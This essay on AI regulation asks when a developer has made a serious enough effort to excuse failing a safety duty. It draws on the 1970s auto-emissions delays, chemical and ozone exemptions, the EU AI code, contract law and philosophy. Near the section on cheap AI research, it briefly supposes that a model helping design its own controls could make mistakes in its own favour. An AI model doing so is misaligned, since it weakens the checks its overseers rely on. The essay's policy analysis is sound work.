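### The carmakers' good faith

Congress had reasons to distrust the carmakers. In March 1964 their trade association announced that the companies aimed to meet California's exhaust limits with their 1967 models. Ford was privately preparing to meet the limits a year earlier, according to a Justice Department memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). An internal Ford document recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture". That August, while California was testing devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers moved the date up to their 1966 models.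 Ford may have wanted a safety margin, but anyone who relied on the public date would have misjudged what the company could do.

The Justice Department sued the carmakers in 1969. The government had encouraged them to develop pollution controls together, but the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" the controls as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The companies agreed to settle that year without admitting liability, so the government never proved the collusion in that case. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The judge noted that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without bringing charges, and that the government's legal theory was new and might fail at trial.

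In January 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" He argued that carmakers had already made the necessary improvements and that going further would cost the country $10 billion, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016).

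Congress disagreed. At the end of 1970 it ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by at least 90 percent from their 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. This was a technology-forcing rule, since no existing car could meet it. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the effect of such rules on new technology depends heavily on how regulators carry them out. In this case a great deal depended on one clause, which allowed a single delay of one year. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the head of the EPA could grant the delay only if all four of these conditions held:

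- It was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare.
- "All good faith efforts" had been made to meet the limits.
- The carmaker had established that effective technology was not available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

A carmaker could therefore prove that the limits were out of reach and still lose because it had not tried hard enough.

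Five carmakers applied in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. The companies and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and it had not done so over the required 50,000 miles. The EPA had adjusted the data to predict that the companies could comply by 1975. General Motors had hardly tested the best type of catalyst, a device that turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. The agency therefore took the emissions of a General Motors engine and assumed that catalysts tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on it.

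The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in February 1973. It held that the carmakers had to prove the technology was unavailable and had done so with real tests. To rebut those tests with a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. But they declined to order the delay, because the EPA had not yet ruled on good faith or the public interest.

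### What the EPA found at Chrysler

William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, granted the delay in April 1973 and set stricter interim limits that would require catalysts on all new passenger cars in California. His decision, which the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works printed in full, describes "impressive strides" by some companies in the eleven months since the refusal. Three General Motors test cars had met the original limits after 50,000 miles. The refusal may have helped by keeping pressure on the companies, although they were already working on catalysts before it.

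The EPA was confident that General Motors could meet the original limits with at least 93 percent of its sales and Ford with 55 percent, but it was not confident that any Chrysler could. A representative of Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, raised doubts about Chrysler's good faith by testifying that Chrysler had refused to buy its catalysts partly because Engelhard had testified at the EPA's hearings the year before. In response, the EPA demanded six volumes of Chrysler's documents and held two more days of hearings.

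In each of the previous three years, Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, or about a third as much relative to sales. A member of its own emissions committee had twice protested that the company was spreading its efforts too thinly. The best catalysts Chrysler had tested came from Engelhard, but in September 1972 it signed a letter of intent with Universal Oil Products, whose version of the catalyst it had never tested in a vehicle. Universal Oil Products was cheaper by about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus concluded that price was a dominant reason for the choice, but he could not determine whether resentment of Engelhard had also played a part.

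Ruckelshaus still found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had acted in good faith. His decisive reason was the harm that refusing a delay might cause, which had little to do with Chrysler's research. Without a delay, Chrysler might have had to close in 1975, hurting its workers, its suppliers and the public. He did not think Congress wanted him to cause that unless he was almost certain of bad faith.

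A good-faith test is weak if failing it destroys the company, since few officials will impose that penalty. Congress could have given Ruckelshaus milder options, such as a shorter delay, a fee for each car over the limit or an order to spend more on research. An AI regulator will face the same difficulty with a large developer whose models hospitals and banks already use, and it will need penalties it is willing to impose.

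Comparing the carmakers with one another also hid a failure they shared. Ruckelshaus called their slowness to pursue other engines "disturbing and frustrating". Honda had built an engine that met the 1975 limits easily and without a catalyst. He thought the American companies could probably have met the limits on large numbers of cars if they had started on such engines early in 1971. He did not call this bad faith, because he was judging with hindsight and nobody yet knew how well Honda's design would work in larger cars. That seems fair, but a regulator should also ask about approaches that the whole industry has ignored.

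### How the limits turned out

Almost all carmakers installed catalysts in 1975, according to the California Air Resources Board, but meeting the full limits took longer. By early 1975 the carmakers were asking for another one-year suspension, this time for the 1977 models, according to a Science article in the Congressional Record (1975). *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control* records that Congress postponed the limits in 1974 and again in 1977, both times at the industry's request, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981. By then most of them had oxygen sensors, on-board computers and catalysts that could treat all three pollutants, according to the EPA.

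The carmakers were probably right that they could not equip every 1975 car in time, but Heinen was wrong to think the work of cutting emissions was done. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth reports that the limit for nitrogen oxides fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 by 2004, a cut of about 98 percent.

Repeated delays can put the company that complies first at a disadvantage. The D.C. Circuit worried about Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its rivals in 1973. If the EPA insisted on the limits and then relaxed them at the last minute for a company that had fallen behind, Ford would have paid for equipment it did not need, and its cars would have performed worse than its competitors'. A company that expects this will wait for the others. A regulator can reduce the problem by deciding early and by making the company that gets a delay pay for it.

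### When the law demands proof of research

Later rules define effort more precisely. Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses". In 1997, the treaty's members set the conditions for this exemption in Decision IX/6. A country had to show that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. It also had to show that users had done everything feasible to reduce their use and emissions, and that research programs were in place to develop alternatives and bring them into use.

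Countries usually received these exemptions for one year at a time, so growers could not rely indefinitely on research they had done once. The United States obtained exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 but only about 235 tonnes for 2016. The research condition doesn't explain the whole decline, since shrinking quotas and rising prices also pushed growers to switch. Eleven years is arguably a long time to keep using a chemical after its phase-out date, but the exemption dwindled instead of becoming permanent.

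The EU's chemicals law, REACH, deals with a harder case, in which an alternative exists but does not work for the company applying for permission. Companies need this permission to keep using certain dangerous substances. An applicant must analyze the alternatives and, where appropriate, describe its own research into them. If suitable alternatives are available, it must also submit a substitution plan with a timetable.

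The EU's General Court explained how these duties fit together in *Sweden v Commission* (2019), a case about pigments containing lead. An applicant that leaves real doubt about whether alternatives exist has not met its burden of proof, and the Commission must refuse permission. If alternatives exist in general but are not feasible for the applicant, it can still get permission if the benefits outweigh the risks and it submits a substitution plan. An AI developer whose system cannot use a safeguard that works elsewhere could get similar treatment. It would have to say what it will change to make the safeguard work, and by what date.

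### The EU code's search rule

The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI contains a small duty to try first. A company that signs it must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most advanced models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already judged acceptable. Otherwise, the company may go without outside evaluators only if it cannot appoint any after a real search. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the company must make "early search efforts", for example through "a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

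A company that can't find an outside evaluator has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. That makes release harder to justify, so the company has a reason to want its search to succeed.

The rule's weak point is the quality of the search. A company could keep a public call open for the full 20 days but offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Other parts of the code help expose this. Evaluators must get adequate access to the model, information, computing power, staff and engineering support, and under the code at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks. The company may not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without permission. A regulator should therefore read the terms of the call and ask the evaluators who declined why they did.

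By late 2025, a large developer would have struggled to claim that no evaluators existed. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies lists nine outside organizations that tested OpenAI's GPT-5, although one was a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. It lists no external evaluators for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI gave evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release, less than the four working weeks expected under the code. Google DeepMind allowed between three and five weeks, and xAI more than five, though neither named its evaluators.

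The code also covers a company's own resources. Management must oversee how these are allocated to the people responsible for managing severe risks, and they must include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The code sets no minimum and requires only that the resources be "appropriate" to the risks. A company must keep records of its key decisions, so the AI Office can at least ask how the company arrived at its budget.

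The code contains a version of the carmakers' good-faith test. A company may deliver its report on a new model's risks up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim report. So little is at stake that the AI Office can refuse the extra time without endangering the company, whereas Ruckelshaus could not refuse the carmakers without endangering them.

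### What laboratories have promised and spent

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third minimum is a judgment about priorities rather than a calculation, and it would be a very large change for most companies.

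OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team formed for this work had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

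Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged computing power would have been a smaller share of its total each year. The pledge covered a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI has bought far more since. A company that sets aside 20 of its 100 units of computing power and then grows to 1,000 is devoting 2 percent to the task. Anyone who accepts such a pledge as evidence of effort should ask what it is a percentage of, who measures it, and what happens if the company breaks it.

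Reliable spending figures are scarce because companies do not report safety research in a common format. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. A third of that would be about $1.7 billion, but the estimate does not separate safety from other research, so it cannot show how far OpenAI was from the target. Regulators could fix this by defining the categories and requiring audits of the figures, as they do for other company accounts.

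To judge a developer's claim that unlearning is impossible, a regulator needs to know how much the developer spent on unlearning, not just how much it spent on safety overall. A developer could spend a third of its budget on safety and nothing on unlearning.

### Criteria for a serious attempt

Chrysler's documents and the later rules suggest six things to examine. None is enough alone, and a company can fake each of them.

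| Criterion | What the developer should supply | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Amount relative to capability spending | Money, staff and computing power spent on this requirement, next to what it spent on making the same model more capable | The total includes ordinary product work |
| Early start | Dated plans, budgets and first results | Work began after the regulator's first letter |
| Several approaches | Attempts that rest on different ideas, including ones the industry has neglected | Five versions of one technique |
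| Competent staff | The team's qualifications, hours and authority | The team kept asking for computing power and did not get it |
| Outside replication | An independent team's attempt, with similar access and enough time | The developer chose the tester and limited what it could see |
| Published failures | Full results of what did not work | A sentence saying that several methods failed |

Safety spending should be judged relative to spending on capabilities, because absolute figures impress people too easily. Suppose a developer spends $2 million trying to make its model's reasoning readable and $800 million, or 400 times as much, making the model more capable. That ratio does not by itself prove that the developer tried too little, because some safety problems are cheap to investigate. But the developer should have to explain why more money would not have helped.

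A late start is often the fact that most damages a developer's defense, since the developer cannot correct it afterward. The time the developer had should be counted from when it could first foresee the duty, which is often years before the deadline. Some of the best options may also be available only early on. By 1973 the American carmakers would have needed more than five years to convert their factories to Honda's engine. Similarly, a developer that waits until it has trained a model can no longer filter the data it trained on.

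To judge whether the team was competent, a regulator could borrow the code's standards for people who evaluate models. Qualifying backgrounds include a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, the design of a recognized evaluation method, and three years of relevant work. The team also needs enough authority to make changes. Chrysler's committee member saw the problem clearly and protested twice, but was only one of the people making the decision.

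When a developer publishes its failed attempts, other developers can avoid repeating them, and outsiders may notice what went wrong. But some failures are dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model kept its knowledge of biological weapons after an attempt to remove it would help people who want that knowledge. The developer should send such results to the regulator in confidence and publish a shorter version.

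A regulator should use the criteria to find weaknesses in a particular claim rather than add them up into a score. A developer with excellent staff, a large budget and one approach may have learned less than a small team that tried four different ideas. An independent audit can check most of the criteria, which makes an audited claim much more credible than an unaudited one. A published safety roadmap, such as Anthropic's, lets a developer set down its plans before it has a reason to claim they are infeasible.

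### When a developer may stop

No company can research a problem forever, so the regulator also needs a rule for deciding when a company has done enough. British safety law has a useful one. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the side of an unsupported underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The Board argued that it could not afford to support every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal replied that some roads were more dangerous than others and that the Board had not shown that supporting this one would cost too much.

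Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer is excused only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between the two, so it must still take a measure whose burden somewhat outweighs the risk. It must judge this as things stood before the accident. British regulators have no single figure for "gross", but they have used factors of roughly 2 to 10, with higher factors for greater risks.

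Suppose a developer is considering a $40 million research program. It has a 1 percent chance of averting $2 billion of harm, perhaps because the harm has a 10 percent chance of happening and the program has a 10 percent chance of finding a way to prevent it. The expected benefit is

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million.

The program costs $40 million, twice its expected benefit of $20 million, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test. But at a disproportion factor of three, the developer must spend up to three times the expected benefit, or $60 million, so the program is compulsory.

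The same calculation determines when the developer may stop. Suppose the program fails, and a second $40 million program would have only a 0.5 percent chance of averting the harm. The expected benefit falls to $10 million and the most the developer must spend falls to $30 million, so it can decline the second program. It has done enough research, but the model's problem remains unsolved, and the developer may have to limit or delay the release.

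This test's weakness is that a small change in a guess can reverse the result. If the chance is 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent, the limit falls to $36 million and the first program is no longer compulsory, so the developer has an obvious reason to prefer the lower number. The regulator should get estimates from several outside experts and record them before the research begins, when nobody knows which number will be convenient. If the experts disagree widely, a cheap pilot study is usually better than arguing about probabilities.

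The extra weight on safety is easiest to defend when the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the product. The Board saved money by leaving its roads unsupported, and its miners took the risk. Similarly, when an AI developer saves $40 million, the risk often falls on people who have never used its model.

### When research becomes cheap

Developers often defend a failure by calling the task an open problem. That used to mean skilled people had worked on it for years, at a cost few companies would pay again, but AI systems have made such work cheaper.

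In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a serious attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

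At that price, $40 million would pay for 400 attempts. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of finding a workable safeguard, the chance of at least one success would be about 98 percent. The true chance would be lower, because attempts by the same model are far from independent and will tend to miss the same ideas. The developer could make the attempts less alike by varying the models, the starting ideas and the people who guide the work. Lower prices also affect the result of the gross-disproportion test. If AI systems can carry out the $40 million program for $4 million with the same chance of success, the program passes even a plain cost-benefit test.

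A developer that calls something an open problem should say which AI systems it used to try to solve it, when, and with how much computing power. A claim that a problem is still open is out of date if it relies on attempts from two years ago and much better systems are now available. Regulators could make such claims expire whenever the developer releases a major new model, since it could have used that model to try again. Companies with the strongest models, including unreleased ones, have the least excuse for not using them on these problems.

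HAWK is a favorable example, however, because other cryptographers can check an attack by working through the mathematics. It is much harder to check that a model has truly lost an ability or that an explanation of its behavior is correct. AI systems may produce hundreds of promising safeguards while people still can't tell which ones work. For problems like these, the developer should put much of the saved money into testing. It should also use independent testers, because a model that helps design its own controls could make mistakes in its own favor.

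### Small firms, spending for show and mixed motives

A duty to invest could favor the largest companies, which can afford research that would bankrupt a start-up. Ruckelshaus accepted that American Motors and International Harvester could do only limited research of their own, and found their efforts adequate for companies of their size. AI regulators can likewise accept small size as a good reason for not inventing a new safeguard, but it is a poor reason for not looking for existing ones, because reading the literature and testing published methods cost much less, especially when AI systems do some of the work. The code for general-purpose AI lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

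Small companies can also share research, and the carmakers' settlement shows the risk of restricting this too broadly. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement prohibited carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The second ban was sensible, but the first created what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an "information vacuum", because the EPA had to assess the industry's technology while the companies could not discuss it with one another. AI developers should be free to share safety results, ideally in public, but not to agree on how little safety work to do or what to tell regulators.

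Some developers will spend money on safety research mainly to show that they tried. They may relabel product work as safety research, or fund a safety team and ignore it. An auditor can detect relabeling by picking projects at random and asking what requirement each was meant to meet. To find out whether a team was ignored, the auditor can ask which decisions would have changed if its research had succeeded. If managers had already fixed the release date and design, success would have made no difference. Spending for show can still produce useful results, because researchers often do honest work for cynical employers, so a regulator should look at the findings before dismissing the effort.

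Safety research may also make AI systems more capable and so increase the danger. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training AI systems on human judgments, partly to make the systems do what people want. The technique later helped make chatbots commercially successful. If developers can count such work toward the share of spending they must devote to safety, they may choose projects they would have paid for anyway.

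This is a serious problem for a general spending target, such as a third of the budget. It matters less when a regulator is judging one infeasibility claim, because the regulator then has to decide whether the developer made a real attempt at the required measure. Research on reliable shutdown is evidence about shutdown even if it also improves the product. When the regulator compares safety spending with capability spending, it could count mixed projects separately and ask the developer to show what it spent beyond its ordinary commercial plans. If a project would make a model significantly more dangerous, the developer should try a safer line of research first, and the regulator should not hold that choice against the developer.

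## Asking whether the developer created the difficulty

A developer can search hard for a solution and still fail because of something it did years earlier. If it built a system that keeps no records, for example, no later effort will recover the missing information. Courts have long refused to excuse people from a duty that they themselves made impossible to perform. The harder questions are how much a person must have contributed to the difficulty to lose that excuse, and whether they also lose every other kind of relief.

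### Two shipping cases

In July 1932 a Canadian fishing company, Maritime National Fish, renewed its hire of the trawler *St. Cuthbert* for another year. The ship could fish only with an otter trawl, a type of net dragged behind it. The company knew when it renewed that, since 1929, it had been an offense to leave a Canadian port to fish with such a net without a license. It operated five of these trawlers and applied for five licenses in March 1933, but the minister would grant only three and asked the company to choose which ships would get them. It named three other ships, told the owners of the *St. Cuthbert* they could have it back, and claimed the contract was over. The owners sued for the rent of $590.97 a month.

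The trial judge excused the company, apparently in the mistaken belief that the law had changed after the renewal. The company lost on appeal, and lost again before the Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, in *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935). The company could have had a license for the *St. Cuthbert* by asking, so "it was their hand that guided the hand of the Minister". The judges considered the company's reasons for preferring its other ships irrelevant. English lawyers call it "frustration" when an outside event ends a contract by making it impossible to perform, and they call the company's situation self-induced frustration.

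In *The Super Servant Two*, the party seeking the excuse had a much more sympathetic case. In July 1980 the Dutch carrier Wijsmuller agreed to move a drilling rig from Japan to the Rotterdam area the following summer. Only unusual vessels could carry such a load, and the contract let Wijsmuller use either *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It planned to use *Super Servant Two*, but in January 1981 that vessel sank in the Zaire River while unloading another rig. Wijsmuller had already promised *Super Servant One* to other customers, and about two weeks after the sinking it told the rig's owners that it would use neither vessel. The parties then agreed on a slower journey by barge and tug, and each sued the other over the extra cost, as the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990) recounts.

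Nobody had yet investigated whether Wijsmuller's carelessness sank the vessel, so the judges considered both possibilities. According to CaseMine's *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, they held that the sinking did not end the contract in either case. Wijsmuller still had a suitable vessel and had chosen to use it for someone else. The judges also rejected Wijsmuller's argument that only deliberate acts or breaches of a legal duty could defeat the excuse. This matters for AI because a developer's design choice may be legal when the developer makes it.

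The ruling is harsh. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a comment on the trial judge's decision in the same case, points out that a supplier who loses part of its stock through no fault of its own will probably be in breach of contract with every customer it cannot supply. The American rule, which requires such a seller to divide its remaining stock among its customers, is more lenient. But Wijsmuller had partly protected itself by negotiating a clause beforehand that let it cancel after accidents at sea, and the courts held that it could rely on this clause if it had not been careless.

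AI developers face similar shortages of engineers and computing power. A developer that says it can't run a required safety test because it has committed all its computing power to a new product is in the trawler company's position. If a developer has too few engineers to meet two safety duties at once, the American approach seems fairer, and the regulator should ask only whether the developer divided the engineers' time sensibly.

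### Zoning, lost records and states

In New York, a self-created difficulty rules out one kind of zoning exemption but not another. A use variance lets a landowner use land in a way the zoning rules forbid, such as opening a shop on a residential street. An area variance relaxes a physical requirement, such as the distance between a building and the edge of the lot. Under the New York State Senate's *Permitted action by board of appeals*, an applicant for a use variance must prove, among other things, that the hardship is not self-created. For an area variance, the zoning board must consider whether the owner created the difficulty, but it may still grant the variance if so. If the board grants either kind, it must grant the smallest variance that is adequate, and it may attach conditions.

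A New York appeals decision on FindLaw applies the milder rule. An owner had asked for a variance for a garage that was already standing. The court accepted that this difficulty could fairly be called self-created, but criticized the zoning board for overlooking that this did not settle the matter.

AI regulators could make the same distinction. Permanent release from a safety duty resembles a use variance because it changes what the developer may do. A developer that created its own difficulty should not get it. A two-month delay is closer to an area variance. Refusing the delay may hurt the developer's customers more than it helps anyone, so the regulator should treat the developer's role in creating the difficulty as one factor among several.

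The closest precedent for a technical system is *Kozlowski v. Sears* (1976), which concerned a filing system. A child in Michigan was severely burned in 1970 when a pair of pajamas caught fire. The child sued the retailer Sears, Roebuck and asked for its records of similar accidents. Sears replied that it filed claims by the claimant's name rather than by product, so there was no practical way to find those records. According to *Court's Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Remove Default Judgment*, the judge held that Sears could not excuse itself by using "a system of record-keeping which conceals rather than discloses relevant records".

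Sears had also done little to get around the problem. It had never asked the pajamas' manufacturer for its records, although it had obtained similar records that way in another case. Instead, it offered to pay for the child's lawyer to travel to Chicago and search the files. The judge refused to lift the default judgment that Sears had already received for failing to produce its documents. He contrasted Sears with a company that would have committed a crime in Switzerland by producing its records from Swiss banks. That company had made extensive efforts to comply, and the U.S. Supreme Court had reversed the dismissal of its case.

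Another federal court repeated the rule about filing systems in 1977, according to the Society of American Archivists. But courts do not always hold a badly organized archive against its owner. *Court Denies Motion to Compel Plaintiff to Correlate Information Produced Electronically* reports that a court sided with Kodak when Sony complained that Kodak's documents were too poorly indexed to use. Kodak had produced the documents as it normally kept them, whereas Sears had not produced its accident records at all. A developer that gives a regulator messy logs has a better case than one whose system makes logs impossible.

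International law has a similar rule for governments. Article 23 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by a United Nations body of legal experts called the International Law Commission, excuses a state for breaking an obligation if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, "either alone or in combination with other factors", or if the state had assumed the risk. The phrase "other factors" matters for AI, where a difficulty usually comes partly from a developer's choices and partly from the limits of the science. But "due to" suggests that the state's conduct must be a real cause and not just one contribution among hundreds.

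### Fault for the failure or for the earlier choice

These rules seem to conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, people appear to escape their duties by making themselves unable to comply. Philosophers call this the problem of culpable inability.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, imagines a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. but went to the movies the night before instead of writing it. At 8:57 the professor insists that the student still has a duty to hand it in by 9. The student replies that it is absurd to demand the impossible. Vranas agrees that the duty has lapsed, but argues that the student is still to blame and deserves to fail the course.

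Vranas supports this with the example of a rare book. You have promised to return it to a friend by 9 a.m., but you lost it abroad. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would like almost as much. Clearly you should buy it and hand it over. But you do not have to give your friend two copies, so the duty to return the first must already have ended, and a new duty has replaced it. A regulator does much the same when it accepts that a developer cannot carry out a measure and requires a substitute.

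Vranas considers a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 a.m. but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. He is to blame for boarding, because he still had a duty to avoid anything that would make him miss the wedding. People also blame him for his absence, but Vranas explains this as blame for a bad consequence of boarding. Some philosophers think instead that boarding was wrong only because missing the wedding was. Vranas answers that if the woman called off the wedding just after he boarded, he would still be to blame for boarding but not for missing the wedding.

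Bradley (2024) argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" changes with the purpose of the conversation. When people are deciding what to do next, "ought" implies "can", so it is pointless to advise the student to hand in a paper in three minutes. When they are assigning blame, "ought" implies "can" unless the person is to blame for the inability. On this view, the student can be at fault for not handing in the paper as well as for going to the movies.

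King (2019) argues in *The Culpable Inability Problem for Synchronic and Diachronic 'Ought Implies Can'* that moving the ability to a different time, such as by saying that a duty binds anyone who could have met it earlier, does not avoid the culpable inability problem. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is also disputed. Some experiments suggest that ordinary people do not accept it, but Cohen replies in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* that the results are compatible with its being both intuitive and true.

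A regulator doesn't need to settle this debate. Vranas and Bradley would both consider it useless to order a developer to do what it can no longer do, and both would still hold the developer responsible. They differ over when the fault occurs, which affects what a regulator may punish. If the fault lies in the earlier choice, the regulator can act as soon as the developer adopts a design that will prevent compliance, but if it lies only in the failure, the regulator must wait until the deadline passes. Acting early is usually better for safety, because the developer may still be able to change the design.

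The student and the bridegroom had already made their promises when they made themselves unable to keep them, but an AI developer often makes the decisive choice before it has promised anything or the duty exists. Vranas's explanation of why boarding the plane was wrong does not cover that case. Bradley relies on a broader principle, that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. To hold a developer responsible for an early choice, a regulator therefore has to show that the developer could have foreseen the duty.

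### Four questions about the earlier choice

The cases and the philosophy suggest a test with four questions. A regulator should ask them about the date the developer made the choice, not the date it claimed the excuse.

| Question | Useful evidence | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the later duty foreseeable? | Published drafts, similar duties elsewhere, the developer's own promises | The choice does not count against the developer |
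| Was there a workable alternative? | Designs that the developer or others had tested by then | The choice does not count against the developer |
| Did the developer know that its choice would rule out the alternative? | Design documents, engineers' warnings | The choice counts only if an ordinary check would have revealed the problem |
| Did it profit from the choice? | Money saved, time gained, customers won | The choice still counts, but the developer has less to give back |

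If the first three answers are yes, the developer created the difficulty. Profit is not essential, since the Privy Council did not care why the trawler company preferred its other ships. But profit is useful evidence of knowledge, because a company that calculated how much a design would save probably also looked at what it would lose. It also shows the regulator how much the developer would gain from being excused.

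A developer that wants permanent release from a duty should have to prove that it did not create the difficulty, as New York requires of applicants for a use variance. The most important cases in AI are likely to be training on data that later has to be removed, training that makes a model's reasoning unreadable, and releasing weights. The example below is an ordinary engineering decision, where it is easier to see whether the developer created the difficulty.

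### The test applied to an invented system

Suppose a company builds a hiring assistant from twelve AI agents that read applications and recommend whom to reject. Its engineers consider two designs. In the first, the agents communicate through a central channel that records every message. In the second, they all write to one shared memory and overwrite each other's notes, so nobody can later tell which agent caused a rejection. The second is faster and saves €3 million a year. The dates are as follows:

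- **10 February 2025:** The government publishes a draft law that would require hiring systems to keep a record of how they reached each rejection.
- **3 April 2025:** The company chooses the shared memory. An engineer's memo warns that the design leaves no usable record and that changing it later would mean rebuilding the system.
- **15 September 2025:** The company launches the assistant.
- **15 January 2026:** Parliament passes the law, which takes effect a year later.
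- **15 November 2026:** The company tells the regulator that compliance is infeasible, because rebuilding the assistant would take 14 months.

The company may well be right that it cannot comply by 15 January 2027. But the draft law had been public for seven weeks when the company chose the design. The recording channel was a workable alternative, provided the engineers had shown it was fast enough for customers. The memo proves that the company knew what it was giving up. It also saved €4 million in the 16 months between the launch and the deadline. Because the company created the difficulty, it should not get a permanent exemption.

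The company might still ask for more time. If it starts rebuilding on the day it makes its claim, it will finish on 15 January 2028, a year late. It would have finished on 15 March 2027, only two months late, if it had started when the law passed. Ten of the twelve months therefore come from waiting, which was a second decision, and the answer to the first question is even clearer for that decision. An extra year would also save the company another €3 million, unless the regulator takes that saving away.

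Suppose instead that the government had published its draft in October 2025, after the launch, and nobody had proposed such a rule before. The company could not have foreseen the duty in April, so it would have a fair claim to the two months that even a prompt rebuild would have taken, but no better claim to the other ten. A regulator that treats the whole delay as one difficulty will either excuse too much or punish the company for a decision that was reasonable at the time.

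### Blame in hindsight

Every design rules something out, so a critic can always find an earlier decision to blame. The developer in the example might have chosen a different programming language, hired other engineers or stayed out of the hiring business. The second question excludes most of these, because the alternative must be one the developer could realistically have chosen and that would have made compliance possible. If companies with the other design have the same difficulty, the choice did not cause it.

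Developers also have good reasons for some choices. A developer that deletes users' conversations after 30 days to protect their privacy may later be unable to reconstruct what its model told someone. If storage is expensive and the developer knew that investigators could want the records, all four answers might be yes, but it would still be unfair to treat this developer like Sears. The regulator should ask whether a careful developer, knowing only what people knew then, could have made the same choice. If so, the regulator should lean toward a substitute measure.

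Asking what the developer knew gives managers a reason to discourage warnings, because an engineer's warning could defeat the company's excuse. The developer should therefore also answer for what an ordinary check would have revealed. A company that made a major design decision without asking what duties were likely should be treated no better than one that asked, wrote down the answer and took a reasonable risk. Regulators could go further and count an honest record in the developer's favor when setting penalties, even if the record also proves that the developer knew.

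### Duties that arise after training

Developers will often say truthfully that a duty did not exist when they trained their model. This is a good answer for that model, unless the duty was foreseeable, but a poor one for the next. The Canadian appeal court that ruled against the trawler company gave a second reason, which the Privy Council did not need to rule on. The company already knew about the licensing law when it renewed its contract, at a rent 25 percent lower, and it had not asked for a clause to protect itself. The court concluded that it had taken the risk of getting no license. Similarly, a developer that reuses an old design for a new model after lawmakers have proposed a duty cannot rely on the date of the original design.

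When a duty becomes foreseeable is a matter of judgment. A speech by one politician is not enough, or developers would have to prepare for every rule that anyone has suggested. A published draft is usually enough, at least for its main requirements, since the details may change. The regulator should be stricter about duties that follow from older and more general ones. A developer may not have foreseen the exact format of a safety report, but it should have expected someone to ask how its system makes decisions about people.

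### Inherited models

Many companies build products on a model that another company trained. They didn't make the choices that shaped the model, and may not know what those choices were, but they did choose to use it, and the same four questions apply to that decision. A bank creates its own difficulty if it picks a model that can't record its decisions when a similar model that can is available at a similar price. If every available model has the same defect, the bank didn't create the difficulty, though it might still have to do without a model.

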